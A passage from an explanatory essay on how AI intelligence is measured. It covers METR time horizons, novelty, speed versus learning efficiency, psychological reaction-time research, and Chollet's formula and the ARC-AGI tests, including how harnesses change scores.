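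An example from METR shows that the time a task takes a human expert only partly predicts whether a model will succeed. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR put the model's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes at the time, so if human time fully determined its chance of success, each of these tasks would be close to a coin toss. All six attempts at a task would then have the same result on only about one task in 32, but they did on about two-thirds. Some other property of the tasks must explain most of the difference between success and failure at this length.

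The scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Fithian used item-response theory, a method from psychological testing that estimates task difficulty and test-takers' ability together. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but difficulty rose steadily for longer tasks. Raising a system's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Hours form a ratio scale, but a task that takes a person twice as long need not be twice as hard for a machine, and a system with twice the horizon need not be twice as able.

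Human time also depends on which humans METR asks. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, calls the sample very small and biased towards METR's peers. METR acknowledges that its contractors start with little context, like new employees, so they probably take longer than someone who does the same work every day. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the estimated gap between a generally skilled programmer and a specialist at up to a factor of ten, so a task that takes the generalist ten hours could take the specialist one.

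Defining a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans helps show how much human work an AI system could take over, as long as the tasks resemble that work. Difficulty could instead be defined by how often AI systems fail, which would put tasks in the right order for machines. But a score would then depend on which machines the tester included, just as an IQ depends on the population, and it would not show what the system can do.

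METR's tasks are mostly self-contained software problems with goals that a program can check. METR has found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the result as a whole. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) extended the time-horizon method to other fields, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. Time horizons grew at similar rates across these fields but from very different levels, and METR expects them to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. A single number for difficulty therefore leaves out the variation across fields that a measure of breadth is supposed to show.

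Evidence from real research work supports the same conclusion. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents succeeded on 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. Placing each group at the geometric mean of its time range and drawing METR's type of curve through the October figures gives a horizon of about 2 hours 13 minutes at 50% and 16 minutes at 80%. The 80% value is only a rough indication because it is far below the task lengths in either group. Naam, who used more of the data and adjusted for unclear or impossible assignments, also gets about 16 minutes for OpenAI, and about 9 minutes for Google.

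By contrast, Naam reads METR's 80% horizon for Mythos Preview as 4 hours and concludes that the famous charts are wrong about real work. The comparison shows that an hour of human work is not a fixed unit of difficulty, because an hour of benchmark work and an hour of work inside a laboratory can differ greatly for the same kind of system. It does not show that METR mismeasured its own tasks, since it involves different models, tasks and ways of judging success.

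### Novelty and transfer

When distance means novelty, the tester needs to know what a system has already seen. For an AI model this is mainly its training data, which companies often keep private. The simplest test uses material that appeared after training ended. Marcus gives the example of watching a brand-new film and discussing its plot sensibly. Such a film is new by date, but its plot may follow the same formula as thousands of earlier films.

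A tester with access to the training data can count the runs of words that a test problem shares with it. Suppose the data contain the sentence "A train leaves Paris at nine and reaches Lyon at eleven", followed by a question about how long the journey takes. A test problem reads "A train leaves Madrid at ten and reaches Seville at twelve". Only one of its nine three-word runs appears in the original, so it looks new, although the same subtraction solves it. A second problem could repeat the original sentence exactly and then ask something that requires an unfamiliar method, and it would look old because all nine runs match.

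A program can try to compare meanings instead of words. It turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings are close together, and measures how far a new task $x$ lies from its nearest neighbour in the training data $T$:

$$d(x) = \min_{z \in T} \lVert f(x) - f(z) \rVert.$$

Here $f$ is the procedure that turns a text into numbers. The result is exact for a given $f$, but a different $f$ can change which of two tasks counts as newer. A procedure that groups texts by subject will put both train problems close to the original, even if only one of them needs a new method.

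Psychologists face a similar problem when they study transfer, the effect of learning one thing on performance at another. Near transfer is to a similar task, as when someone who can drive a car learns to drive a van. Far transfer is to a very different one, as when chess lessons improve a child's mathematics. In 1901 Thorndike and Robert Woodworth trained people to estimate the areas of rectangles, and found that the improvement carried over only partly to other sizes and shapes. They explained transfer by the elements that two tasks have in common. On that account, a new task is more distant the fewer elements it shares with old ones, but counting elements is again difficult. Driving a car and driving a van could be said to share one element, the steering wheel, or dozens of separate habits of attention and movement.

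Measuring transfer also requires knowing what the learner has learned before. A psychologist can give two groups different lessons, then give both the same new task and compare the results to see the effect of the lessons. But nobody can control everything the participants learned before the experiment. An experimenter who trains a small AI model from scratch has the full record of its training. Outsiders usually have to guess what a large commercial model was trained on.

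METR's November update offers an indirect comparison. Newsroom America says that reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, has driven progress in coding and mathematics because a program can check the answers. It is harder to use for work that calls for judgement, such as choosing a new direction for research, so that work probably lies further from what the models have practised. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 do better on the design tasks, reaching what METR calls "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

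OpenAI's agents also do much better at some kinds of research work than others. They succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% that involved launching them, and 25% that involved writing code to run finished models. Unfamiliarity might explain part of these gaps, but the tasks may also differ in length, in how clearly the goal is stated, and in how easily an agent can check its own work. METR's judgement tasks may differ in the same ways, so a low score on an unusual task does not show that novelty caused the failure.

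To isolate novelty, a tester would have to change how familiar a task is while keeping its difficulty and scoring the same. One way is to alter the rules of a game the system knows, one at a time, choosing changes that leave the game equally hard for people who learn it from scratch. One system might win 95% of games under the usual rules but 30% after three changes, while another wins 75% and then 65%. The first system goes further if distance means handling harder tasks of a familiar kind, and the second goes further if it means handling newer tasks.

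## Speed of work

Speed is easier to measure than distance because a tester needs only a clock and a task that every candidate can already do. It is harder to say whether a system that does the same task faster is more intelligent.

One argument for counting speed as part of intelligence is that some tasks have deadlines. A doctor who takes an hour to recognise a heart attack is much less useful than one who takes a minute, even if both are always right. A fast system can also use the time it saves to search further. A chess program that examines positions until its clock runs out will examine twice as many on a computer twice as fast, and may find a better move. The gain can be small, though. If every position allows 30 moves and the program examines them all, looking one move further ahead takes 30 times as much work, so a computer 1,000 times as fast adds only about two moves.

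A large enough difference in speed could still matter a great deal. In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vinge (1993) asked readers to imagine being locked in their homes by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. A year for the prisoner would be about 32 seconds for the masters. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would find a way out within a few years of the prisoner's own time.

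The argument against counting speed as intelligence is that doubling a computer's clock rate changes none of its answers. If the chess program always stops after a million positions, it will choose the same move on a faster machine, only sooner. Vinge himself called fast thinking "weak superhumanity" and doubted that a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight. This is an intuition that nobody has tested, but it helps explain why extra time helps the prisoner, whose human mind can already plan an escape.

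The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the same distinction in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 5*, a summary of the relevant chapter, a speed superintelligence could do what a person does, but faster. A quality superintelligence could do intellectual tasks that people cannot do in practice, and need not be faster at anything else. Bostrom's third kind, collective superintelligence, combines many smaller intellects and works best on tasks they can divide among themselves, like the jobs for which Thorndike's employer could hire more workers.

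Having a better method is different from working faster, though one objection is that quality can be reduced to speed. A person with enough paper can carry out the steps of any computer program by hand, so a machine that solves problems beyond us might just be doing the same steps faster. At one step a second, a person would need almost 32 years to carry out a billion steps, which a computer can do in about a second. But the person also needs the program, and someone who lacks the right method will not find it by following the wrong one more quickly.

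### Reaction times and test scores

Some psychologists have nevertheless proposed that speed explains general ability. *Binet's Error* describes the idea with a computer analogy in which everyone runs essentially the same mental program, but some people have faster processors. To test it, psychologists use tasks so easy that almost anyone can get them right, and check whether people who do them faster also score higher on intelligence tests.

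In a simple reaction-time task, a person presses a button as soon as a signal appears. In a choice task, any of several signals can appear, and the person presses the button that matches it. *Intelligence and speed of information-processing* (Sheppard and Vernon, 2008) reviewed 172 studies of mental speed with 53,542 participants and found that faster people tended to score higher on intelligence tests. For some measures, the relationship was stronger when the speed task was more complex. *The relationship between intelligence and reaction time varies with age* (Der and Deary, 2017) gives the review's correlations with *g* as −0.22 for simple reaction time and −0.40 for choosing among eight responses. The correlations are negative because a shorter time tends to go with a higher score.

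Der and Deary also tested 2,196 people from the Glasgow area, who were about 30, 50 or 69 years old. Within the age groups, the correlation with intelligence scores ranged from −0.27 to −0.32 for simple reaction time and from −0.44 to −0.53 for a choice between four digits. When they combined the groups, the second correlation strengthened to −0.58. Older people were slower and scored lower, so mixing ages exaggerates the relationship. The intelligence test had 65 questions and a ten-minute limit, which may exaggerate it further, because quick people have time to attempt more questions.

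Inspection time is how long a person needs to see a simple shape to identify it. It does not include the time they take to reply, so the speed of their hand does not affect it. One small study, *Two Speed Factors of Visual Recognition Independently Correlated with Fluid Intelligence*, found an average inspection time of about 50 milliseconds and a correlation of −0.34 with scores on Raven's matrices, a test in which people choose the piece that completes a pattern.

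A later paper, *A meta-analysis of the worst performance rule* (Schubert, 2019), combined 23 datasets with 3,767 participants. The correlation between response time and intelligence was −0.18 for people's fastest responses, −0.28 for their average ones and −0.33 for their slowest. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in intelligence that response time predicts, which is about 3%, 8% and 11% respectively. Schubert et al. (2022) put the usual overlap between speed and intelligence at up to 10%, but at about 20% to 50% when speed is measured with a broad set of reaction-time tasks.

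Even the higher correlations would not make speed part of intelligence. Taller people tend to weigh more, but weight is not part of height. A causal link would not make speed part of intelligence either, since good nutrition makes children taller but is not part of their height.

It is also unclear whether speed causes intelligence. In *Faster, but not smarter*, Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues (2018) gave people nicotine through the skin in a double-blind experiment. Nicotine shortened reaction times on a memory task but had no statistically significant effect on intelligence scores. This result is weaker than the title suggests, because the study was small and could easily have missed a modest effect. *Faster equals smarter?*, the same researchers' conference summary, gives a $p$-value of 0.078 for the effect on intelligence, so a difference at least that large would arise about 8% of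 the time if nicotine did nothing.

Schubert and Frischkorn (2020), in *Neurocognitive Psychometrics of Intelligence*, suggest that the structure of brain networks affects both speed and intelligence, which would produce a correlation even if neither caused the other. They also cite studies that followed children over time and support a different explanation, in which better brain connections increase speed, greater speed increases working memory capacity, and greater capacity improves reasoning. It therefore remains unclear whether speed contributes to intelligence.

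### Trading accuracy for speed

A short reaction time can mean that someone thinks quickly or that they answer before they are sure. The diffusion model separates the two. It treats a choice between two answers as the gradual collection of noisy evidence, which stops when the total reaches a threshold for one answer or the other. If the person starts halfway between the thresholds, the chance of a correct answer $P$ and the average decision time $T$ are

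$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-av}}, \qquad T = \frac{a}{2v}\tanh\frac{av}{2}.$$

Here $v$ is the rate at which the person takes in evidence, and $a$ is the gap between the thresholds, which is wider for a more cautious person. The formulas set the amount of noise to 1 and leave out the time needed to see the question and press a key. Four imaginary people would perform as follows:

| Person | Rate $v$ | Caution $a$ | Correct answers | Decision time |
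|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 2 | 88% | 0.76 seconds |
| Ben | 1 | 4 | 98% | 1.93 seconds |
| Cara | 2 | 2 | 98% | 0.48 seconds |
| Dan | 2 | 4 | 99.97% | 1.00 seconds |

Ann and Ben take in evidence at the same rate, but Ben is slower and more accurate because he waits for more of it. Dan takes in evidence twice as fast as Ann but answers later than she does. A tester who looked only at reaction times would conclude that Ann thinks faster than Dan.

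Schubert and Frischkorn report that the rate $v$ correlates with intelligence at 0.60 to 0.90 in several studies, far more strongly than reaction time does. This is the best psychological evidence for including speed, but the rate measures more than speed. Cara answers sooner than Ann and makes fewer mistakes, although both are equally cautious. The rate also falls on harder questions, so it partly measures how good someone is at the task. That makes the correlation less surprising, since people who are good at one mental task tend to do well on others.

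On difficult problems, working slowly can be a sign of ability. *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?* (Gonthier, 2023) reviews studies in which abler people spent much longer on hard problems than on easy ones. Gonthier also gave people Raven's matrices under three degrees of time pressure. Even a mild limit, which left everyone enough time to finish at a leisurely pace, made people speed up from the first puzzle. Time pressure lowered accuracy by about a third of a standard deviation. Accuracy fell even after Gonthier controlled for time spent on each puzzle, so pressure seems to have changed how people reasoned as well as how long they spent reasoning. People under time pressure were also less confident and used poorer strategies.

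Gonthier acknowledges the intuition behind Thorndike's principle that, other things being equal, the faster person is more intelligent. That principle ranks Cara above Ben, but it cannot rank Ann against Dan. To compare those two, a tester has to decide how many seconds saved make up for one mistake, and that number will differ between a quiz show and an operating theatre.

### How the time allowed changes AI rankings

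The time limit on a test can also change whether people or machines score higher. In November 2024, METR released RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks in AI. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2025) reports that the best AI systems scored four times as high as human experts when given two hours, but the humans scored twice as high as the AI systems when given 32 hours. A report that gave only one of these results would mislead anyone who had the other amount of time. The AI systems probably made progress almost at once and then gained little from more hours, while the humans needed time to understand the problem but kept improving.

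Those results describe the systems of 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a task that the company gives every model it releases. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and must shorten the running time as much as it can, without breaking any of the tests that the original code passes. It can rewrite the code, run it, time it and try again. The score is the speed of the finished code, so it measures the quality of Claude's solution, not how quickly Claude found it.

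In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic says a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast. It warns against relying on the multiple itself, because it depends on how wasteful the starting code is. Removing all the waste from a program doubles its speed if half its running time was wasted, but makes it 50 times as fast if 98% was.

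The comparison is also an incomplete measure of working speed. Anthropic states the hours for the human but not for Claude, and it does not say what a person could achieve in a week, which matters because the human experts on RE-Bench gained so much from extra time. METR's time horizon has grown greatly since 2024, but it measures how long tasks take people, so it does not show whether humans or AI would now do better with a 32-hour budget.

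In another Anthropic study, two researchers and a group of Claude agents worked separately on how well a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. The researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, and their computation cost about $18,000, or $22.50 an hour.

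The agents' result was far better, but they also did much more work. If each researcher worked 40 hours, the pair spent 80 hours, a tenth of the agents' total. The researchers recovered about 0.29 percentage points an hour, compared with 0.12 for the agents, although the final part of the gap may have been the hardest to close. The agents worked in parallel, so their 800 hours took less calendar time. Twenty agents, for example, could do that much work in 40 hours. Which group was faster therefore depends on whether one counts hours of work or hours until the result arrives. Anthropic adds that people chose the problem and the scoring method, and that the agents' solution did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

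### Buying accuracy with computation

An AI model can also use extra time within a single answer to write out intermediate steps, check them and try another approach. Stanford HAI describes an early example from 2024, OpenAI's o1, which scored 74.4% on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, while GPT-4o scored 9.3%. But o1 was nearly six times as expensive and 30 times slower.

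If that difference in speed held on the exam, GPT-4o could answer 30 questions in the time o1 took to answer one. In that time GPT-4o would average 2.8 correct answers and o1 would average 0.74, so GPT-4o would produce correct answers almost four times as fast, along with about 27 wrong ones. GPT-4o could be the better choice for someone who has many questions and can recognise a correct answer at a glance, but someone who needs the answer to one particular question would do better with o1.

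A system can also buy accuracy by trying the same problem several times. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

A system that succeeds 20% of the time has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. But, as with the researcher's ten proposed proofs, this helps only if a person or program can identify the correct attempt.

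Without such a check, the system can choose its most common answer. If it gets a yes-or-no question right 60% of the time, a majority vote over 11 independent attempts raises accuracy to 75%, but if it is right only 40% of the time, the same vote lowers accuracy to 25%. Voting generally helps less than this calculation suggests, because a model's attempts tend to repeat the same mistakes. More computation can make a useful method more reliable, but it cannot be counted on to supply a missing one, just as extra years could not for the fast dog.

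Reports of a score should therefore state the time and computation used to achieve it. In a later edition of the same chapter, Stanford HAI reports that Google's Gemini Deep Think earned 35 points at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad within the 4.5-hour limit. The limit makes this score easier to compare with a human contestant's, but it does not determine how much computation the system uses, because a company can run many chips at once. Doubling the number of chips can double the number of attempts a system makes before the deadline without making any single attempt faster.

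The most informative report would give a system's success rate at several time limits and costs, since the ranking of two systems may change as either increases. It would also avoid counting speed twice, which happens under the three-part definition when a tester multiplies a speed score by another score that was earned under a time limit and so already depends partly on speed.

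## Speed of learning: Chollet's definition and the ARC tests

A system can work fast at something it took a very long time to learn. Learning efficiency accounts for that learning time, which working speed leaves out. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) defined intelligence as learning efficiency and treated skill as its product.

### How developers can buy skill

Chollet argues that developers can make a machine more skilled at a task without making it any better at learning, either by building in their own knowledge of the task or by supplying more training data. IBM's engineers built knowledge of chess into Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but was no use for anything except similar board games. OpenAI Five relied on data, training on 45,000 years' worth of the video game Dota 2 before beating top human players. But it could handle only 16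 of the game's more than 100 characters, and when OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably within days.

An extreme case is a program with a table that stores a good move for each of many situations. In a new situation, the program copies the move stored for the most similar situation. If developers can generate unlimited examples, as they can for any video game, they can keep adding to the table until the program plays as well as they like, but its ability to generalise never improves.

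Skill is better evidence of intelligence in people than in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it with abilities that would also serve for other tasks. A machine's skill may only be evidence that its designers are intelligent. If an engineer solves an IQ puzzle and writes the solution into a program, the program will get the puzzle right even though the engineer did the thinking.

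Chollet accepts that skill is the right thing to measure when someone wants a machine for only one task. His argument is strongest for single tasks that developers know in advance. Giving a machine skill at thousands of unrelated tasks is much harder, and many people would call such a machine intelligent, however it acquired the skill. Chollet worries that it might still fail in situations its developers did not plan for.

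### The formula

Chollet defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it gains new skills across a chosen scope of tasks, once a tester has allowed for its priors, its experience and the generalisation difficulty of the tasks. The scope is the set of tasks under consideration. Priors are the relevant knowledge a system has before it starts on a task, and experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how far the task requires the system to go beyond what its training situations show. In slightly simplified notation, the formula is

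$$I = \operatorname*{Avg}_{T \in \text{scope}} \left[ \omega_T\, \theta_T \sum_{C} p(C)\, \frac{G}{P + E} \right].$$

For each task $T$, $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as solving it, and $\omega_T$ is the value the tester places on solving it. $C$ is a curriculum, the sequence of situations and feedback from which the system learns, and $p(C)$ is its probability. The sum includes only curricula that bring the system up to the required skill, so a system that reaches that skill half the time earns about half the credit. $G$ is generalisation difficulty, $P$ is priors and $E$ is experience.

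Chollet measures these last three quantities by the lengths of computer programs. Let $S$ be the shortest program that does the task well enough, and $H(S)$ its length. Let $H(S \mid x)$ be the length of the shortest program that produces $S$ with the help of some other information $x$. If $B$ is the system before it starts learning, then

$$P = \frac{H(S) - H(S \mid B)}{H(S)}.$$

Suppose $S$ is 20 units long, but a program that can draw on $B$ needs only 15 units to produce it. The system then starts with 5 units of the solution, and $P$ is 5/20.

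Experience adds up, over all the steps of learning, how much each new piece of data could shorten what remains:

$$E = \frac{1}{H(S)} \sum_t \left[ H(S \mid B_t) - H(S \mid B_t, d_t) \right],$$

where $B_t$ is the system at step $t$ and $d_t$ is the data it receives. Irrelevant data adds nothing, and neither does repetition of something the learner has already absorbed. Repetition does count for a learner who has not absorbed it yet.

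Suppose Ines and Omar reach the same skill on the same task, and both start with 5 units of priors. Ines needs one lesson containing 10 units of useful information. Omar needs to hear that lesson ten times, so he uses 100 units of experience. If we set everything else in the formula to 1 and leave out the division by $H(S)$, Ines scores 1/(5 + 10) = 1/15 and Omar scores 1/(5 + 100) = 1/105, which is one-seventh of her score. Dividing priors and experience by the 20-unit length of the solution would multiply both scores by 20 and leave the ratio the same.

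Now suppose Lena starts with 14 units of priors, so she needs only 1 unit of experience. A tester who counted only experience would call her ten times as efficient as Ines, but the formula gives them the same score because Lena's priors and experience also total 15.

For generalisation difficulty, let $R$ be the shortest program that would have performed best in the training situations. Then

$$G = \frac{H(S \mid R, B)}{H(S)}.$$

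Chollet describes this as the share of the solution that training explains, but his formula gives the share that training leaves unexplained. He illustrates the idea with points on a line. A learner sees that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". One of the shortest rules that fit both points is "true if greater than zero". If the next point, −0.1, turns out to be "true", that rule fails. A longer program that stored both points and copied the label of the nearer one would succeed, because −0.1 is closer to 0.15 than to −0.75. A learner who keeps only the simplest rule that fits past cases may therefore discard information needed for the next one.

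Prior knowledge therefore lowers a score by raising $P$, and can lower it further by reducing $G$. If a system already contains the whole solution to a task, $G$ is close to zero and so is its score for that task, however well it performs. Chollet intends this result for Deep Blue at chess.

The average in the formula does not reward breadth by itself. If a tester scored each system only on the tasks it can learn, a system that learns one task very efficiently would beat one that learns it just as efficiently and a hundred others slightly less so. Chollet avoids this by requiring testers to compare only systems with the same scope, and at the same level of skill.

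### What a learner starts with

No general method can calculate the length of the shortest program for a task, so a tester can only approximate these quantities. Priors are especially hard to approximate. An adult starts a new puzzle with whatever evolution built into the brain, plus decades of experience, and a large AI model starts with whatever it absorbed in training. Only the part relevant to the puzzle counts, and nobody knows how to find and measure that part in a brain or a model.

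It is also unclear what counts as a prior. Chollet wants to control for knowledge about the world, such as the fact that objects persist when out of sight, but not for learning strategies, which he considers part of intelligence. He admits that the boundary is partly subjective. The brain's built-in ability to navigate could count as knowledge of space or as a method for learning about it, and the choice changes the score.

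Chollet's practical solution is to compare only systems with similar priors. The more intelligent system is then the one that needs less experience to reach the chosen skill. For comparisons with people, he uses the priors that Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology, attributes to infants. According to the theory, infants expect objects to hold together and persist, expect some things to act with goals, and have a basic grasp of small numbers and geometry.

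Chollet chose human-like priors deliberately, because he thinks human intelligence is general only within a limited range. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when psychologists ask them for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest computer methods. They handle puzzles in two dimensions well, in three less well, and in four hardly at all. Chollet therefore rejects the absolute scale that Legg and Hutter propose and measures intelligence by tasks relevant to humans. This puts a machine with very different built-in knowledge at a disadvantage, and it might score badly even if it learns efficiently in its own domain. The tests are not designed to find such intelligence, though Chollet does not deny that it could exist or be valuable.

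Thorndike and colleagues did not find that learning tests predicted intellect better than ordinary tests, but this is only weak evidence against Chollet. People start with similar brains and have to learn most of what they know, so a vocabulary test partly reflects years of learning, while a learning test samples an hour of it. Existing skill can therefore stand in for learning efficiency among people with similar schooling, but not among machines, because developers decide how much training each machine gets. Chollet's definition may add little when psychologists rank people but a great deal when they compare people with AI systems.

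### The first ARC tests

In the same paper, Chollet introduced his own test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows about three pairs of coloured grids. In one task, a diagonal line in the first grid of each pair continues in the second until it bounces off a red obstacle. The test-taker must work out the rule and has three attempts to draw the answer for a new grid. Every task is different and requires only Core Knowledge, and 200 of the 1,000 tasks are secret.

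ARC-AGI-1 gives test-takers only a few examples per task and checks whether they can find the rule. It marks each task as solved or unsolved, so it does not measure how much experience each test-taker would have needed. Chollet listed this marking among the test's weaknesses, and noted that it also lacks a measure of generalisation difficulty and evidence that its scores predict success elsewhere. He suggested that a better test would let people and machines ask for more examples and would count how many they used.

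The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, now runs the tests and competitions, and its *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives their history. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the secret tasks by trying huge numbers of programs built from hand-written parts. By 2024 the best competition entry had reached 53.5%. In March 2025 the foundation released ARC-AGI-2, whose tasks take people about 300 seconds each instead of 30, and that year's winner scored 24%. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 in July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

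ARC Prize believes that part of this progress came from training on tasks like ARC's, whether or not developers intended it. A model can generate new ARC-style tasks, solve them, check the answers with a program and then train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of repetitions, the training tasks cover the possible tasks so densely that the model hardly needs to adapt to a new one, much as with Chollet's table of moves. In 2019 Chollet tried to choose tasks that would be hard to generate in bulk, but that no longer prevents this kind of training.

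The foundation's evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received grids of numbers, with no mention of ARC or of colours, but its reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses. This strongly suggests that Gemini had seen a lot of ARC material, but it does not show how much of the model's score depended on that. ARC Prize also credits the newer reasoning models with some real fluid ability, because models that answer without extended reasoning still do poorly on ARC-AGI-1.

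### Counting actions in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or how to win. Games have several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

The foundation also tries to keep the games different from one another. Its designers treat two games as probably too similar if a single program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions joined together. This test is a rough, practical version of Chollet's use of program length.

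To set a human standard, ARC Prize had ten members of the public try each game and kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level. So its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games does not mean that a typical person solves them all.

The test counts actions, which *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) equates with learning efficiency. The official formula for a completed level, as *VISTA* (2026) gives it, is

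$$\text{level score} = \min\left(1.15, \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right),$$

where $a$ is the number of actions the AI system takes and $h$ is roughly the median number among people who completed the level. If $h$ is 10, a system that takes 10 actions scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 50 scores 4%. Levels the system does not finish score zero. Later levels carry more weight, and a game's score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed. In a game with five levels, for example, a system that matched people on the first three and then failed would get (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%.

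The total is hard to interpret because the formula squares the ratio and then averages the results. A score of 25% could mean that a system finished every level with twice as many actions as people needed, or that it matched people on a quarter of the games and failed completely on the rest.

Counting actions is also an imperfect way to measure experience. A player who grasps the rules at once but plans poorly can use as many actions as one who learns slowly and then plans perfectly. As *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out, thinking does not lower the score, so a system can consider thousands of possible moves between actions. This is consistent with Chollet's formula, which counts information but not computation. He suggested that other versions could include computation, time or energy.

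### Scores and harnesses

At the March release, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 0.37%, ahead of GPT-5.4 at 0.26% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.25%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. ARC Prize then compared systems with the second-best of the ten people. Under the revised rules in April, Opus 4.6 led with 0.50% and Gemini had 0.40%.

The scores since then depend heavily on the harness, the software that passes each screen to a model, stores what it should remember and sends back its moves:

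| 2026 | System | Set-up | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Official | Semi-private | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | Semi-private | 7.8% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | Public | 13.3% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's settings | Public | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Official | Semi-private | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness | Semi-private | 62.7% |
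| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter harness | Semi-private | 99.9% |

ARC Prize tests commercial models on the 55 semi-private games, which it keeps off the web and which are harder than the 25 public games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but the two models played different games.

At first ARC Prize did not allow harnesses in official scores, because an engineer can write knowledge of the games into one. In an early experiment, Opus 4.6 scored 0% on one game without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. On another game it scored 0% both with and without the harness. In Chollet's terms, the engineers had raised the model's skill on the first game by supplying priors, and those priors did not transfer to the second.

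In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI objected that the official set-up hid its model's ability to learn. The software discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again. The software also deleted the oldest moves when the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized older moves instead of deleting them, a method called compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The company estimated from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester would score 48%.

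OpenAI's objection is reasonable. A person who forgot every thought after each move would also do badly, and a general memory contains no information about any particular game. Chollet replied that he considers settings fair if all customers can use them, nobody developed them for ARC-AGI-3, and testers report the settings and costs. He still objects to harnesses made for the benchmark.

ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result. Its Standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and lets it keep whatever notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses the memory features that a model's developer designed for it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, at different reasoning-effort settings. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra still scored 96.7% in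 the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none". Better memory thus helped far more than extra reasoning did. TNW also notes that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness, so the comparable figure for Astra is 62.7%.

Strands Agents claims a higher score of 99.95% for Opus 5 running in its own harness. This self-reported score measures the model and the harness together.

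### Efficient learning or more training

OpenAI interprets the results as evidence that its models learn well when they can remember what they have done. On its launch page for Astra, OpenAI says the model has reached the top of ARC-AGI-3's scale. ARC Prize also considers Astra a major advance. The foundation had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even when they solved a game. Instead, at its highest reasoning setting in the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. It recorded objects and rules in its own compact notation and used it to plan its moves. But ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

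Astra was less efficient with money. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they completed.

The action counts are good evidence that Astra needs little experience within a new game of this kind. They do not show that it learns more efficiently than people in Chollet's full sense, because the test relies on an unchecked assumption that everyone starts with similar priors. If a developer trained a model on thousands of similar games, the model, like Lena, would need little experience because it started with most of the solution. The foundation keeps its test games secret and makes them different from the public ones, but developers can still train on the general format.

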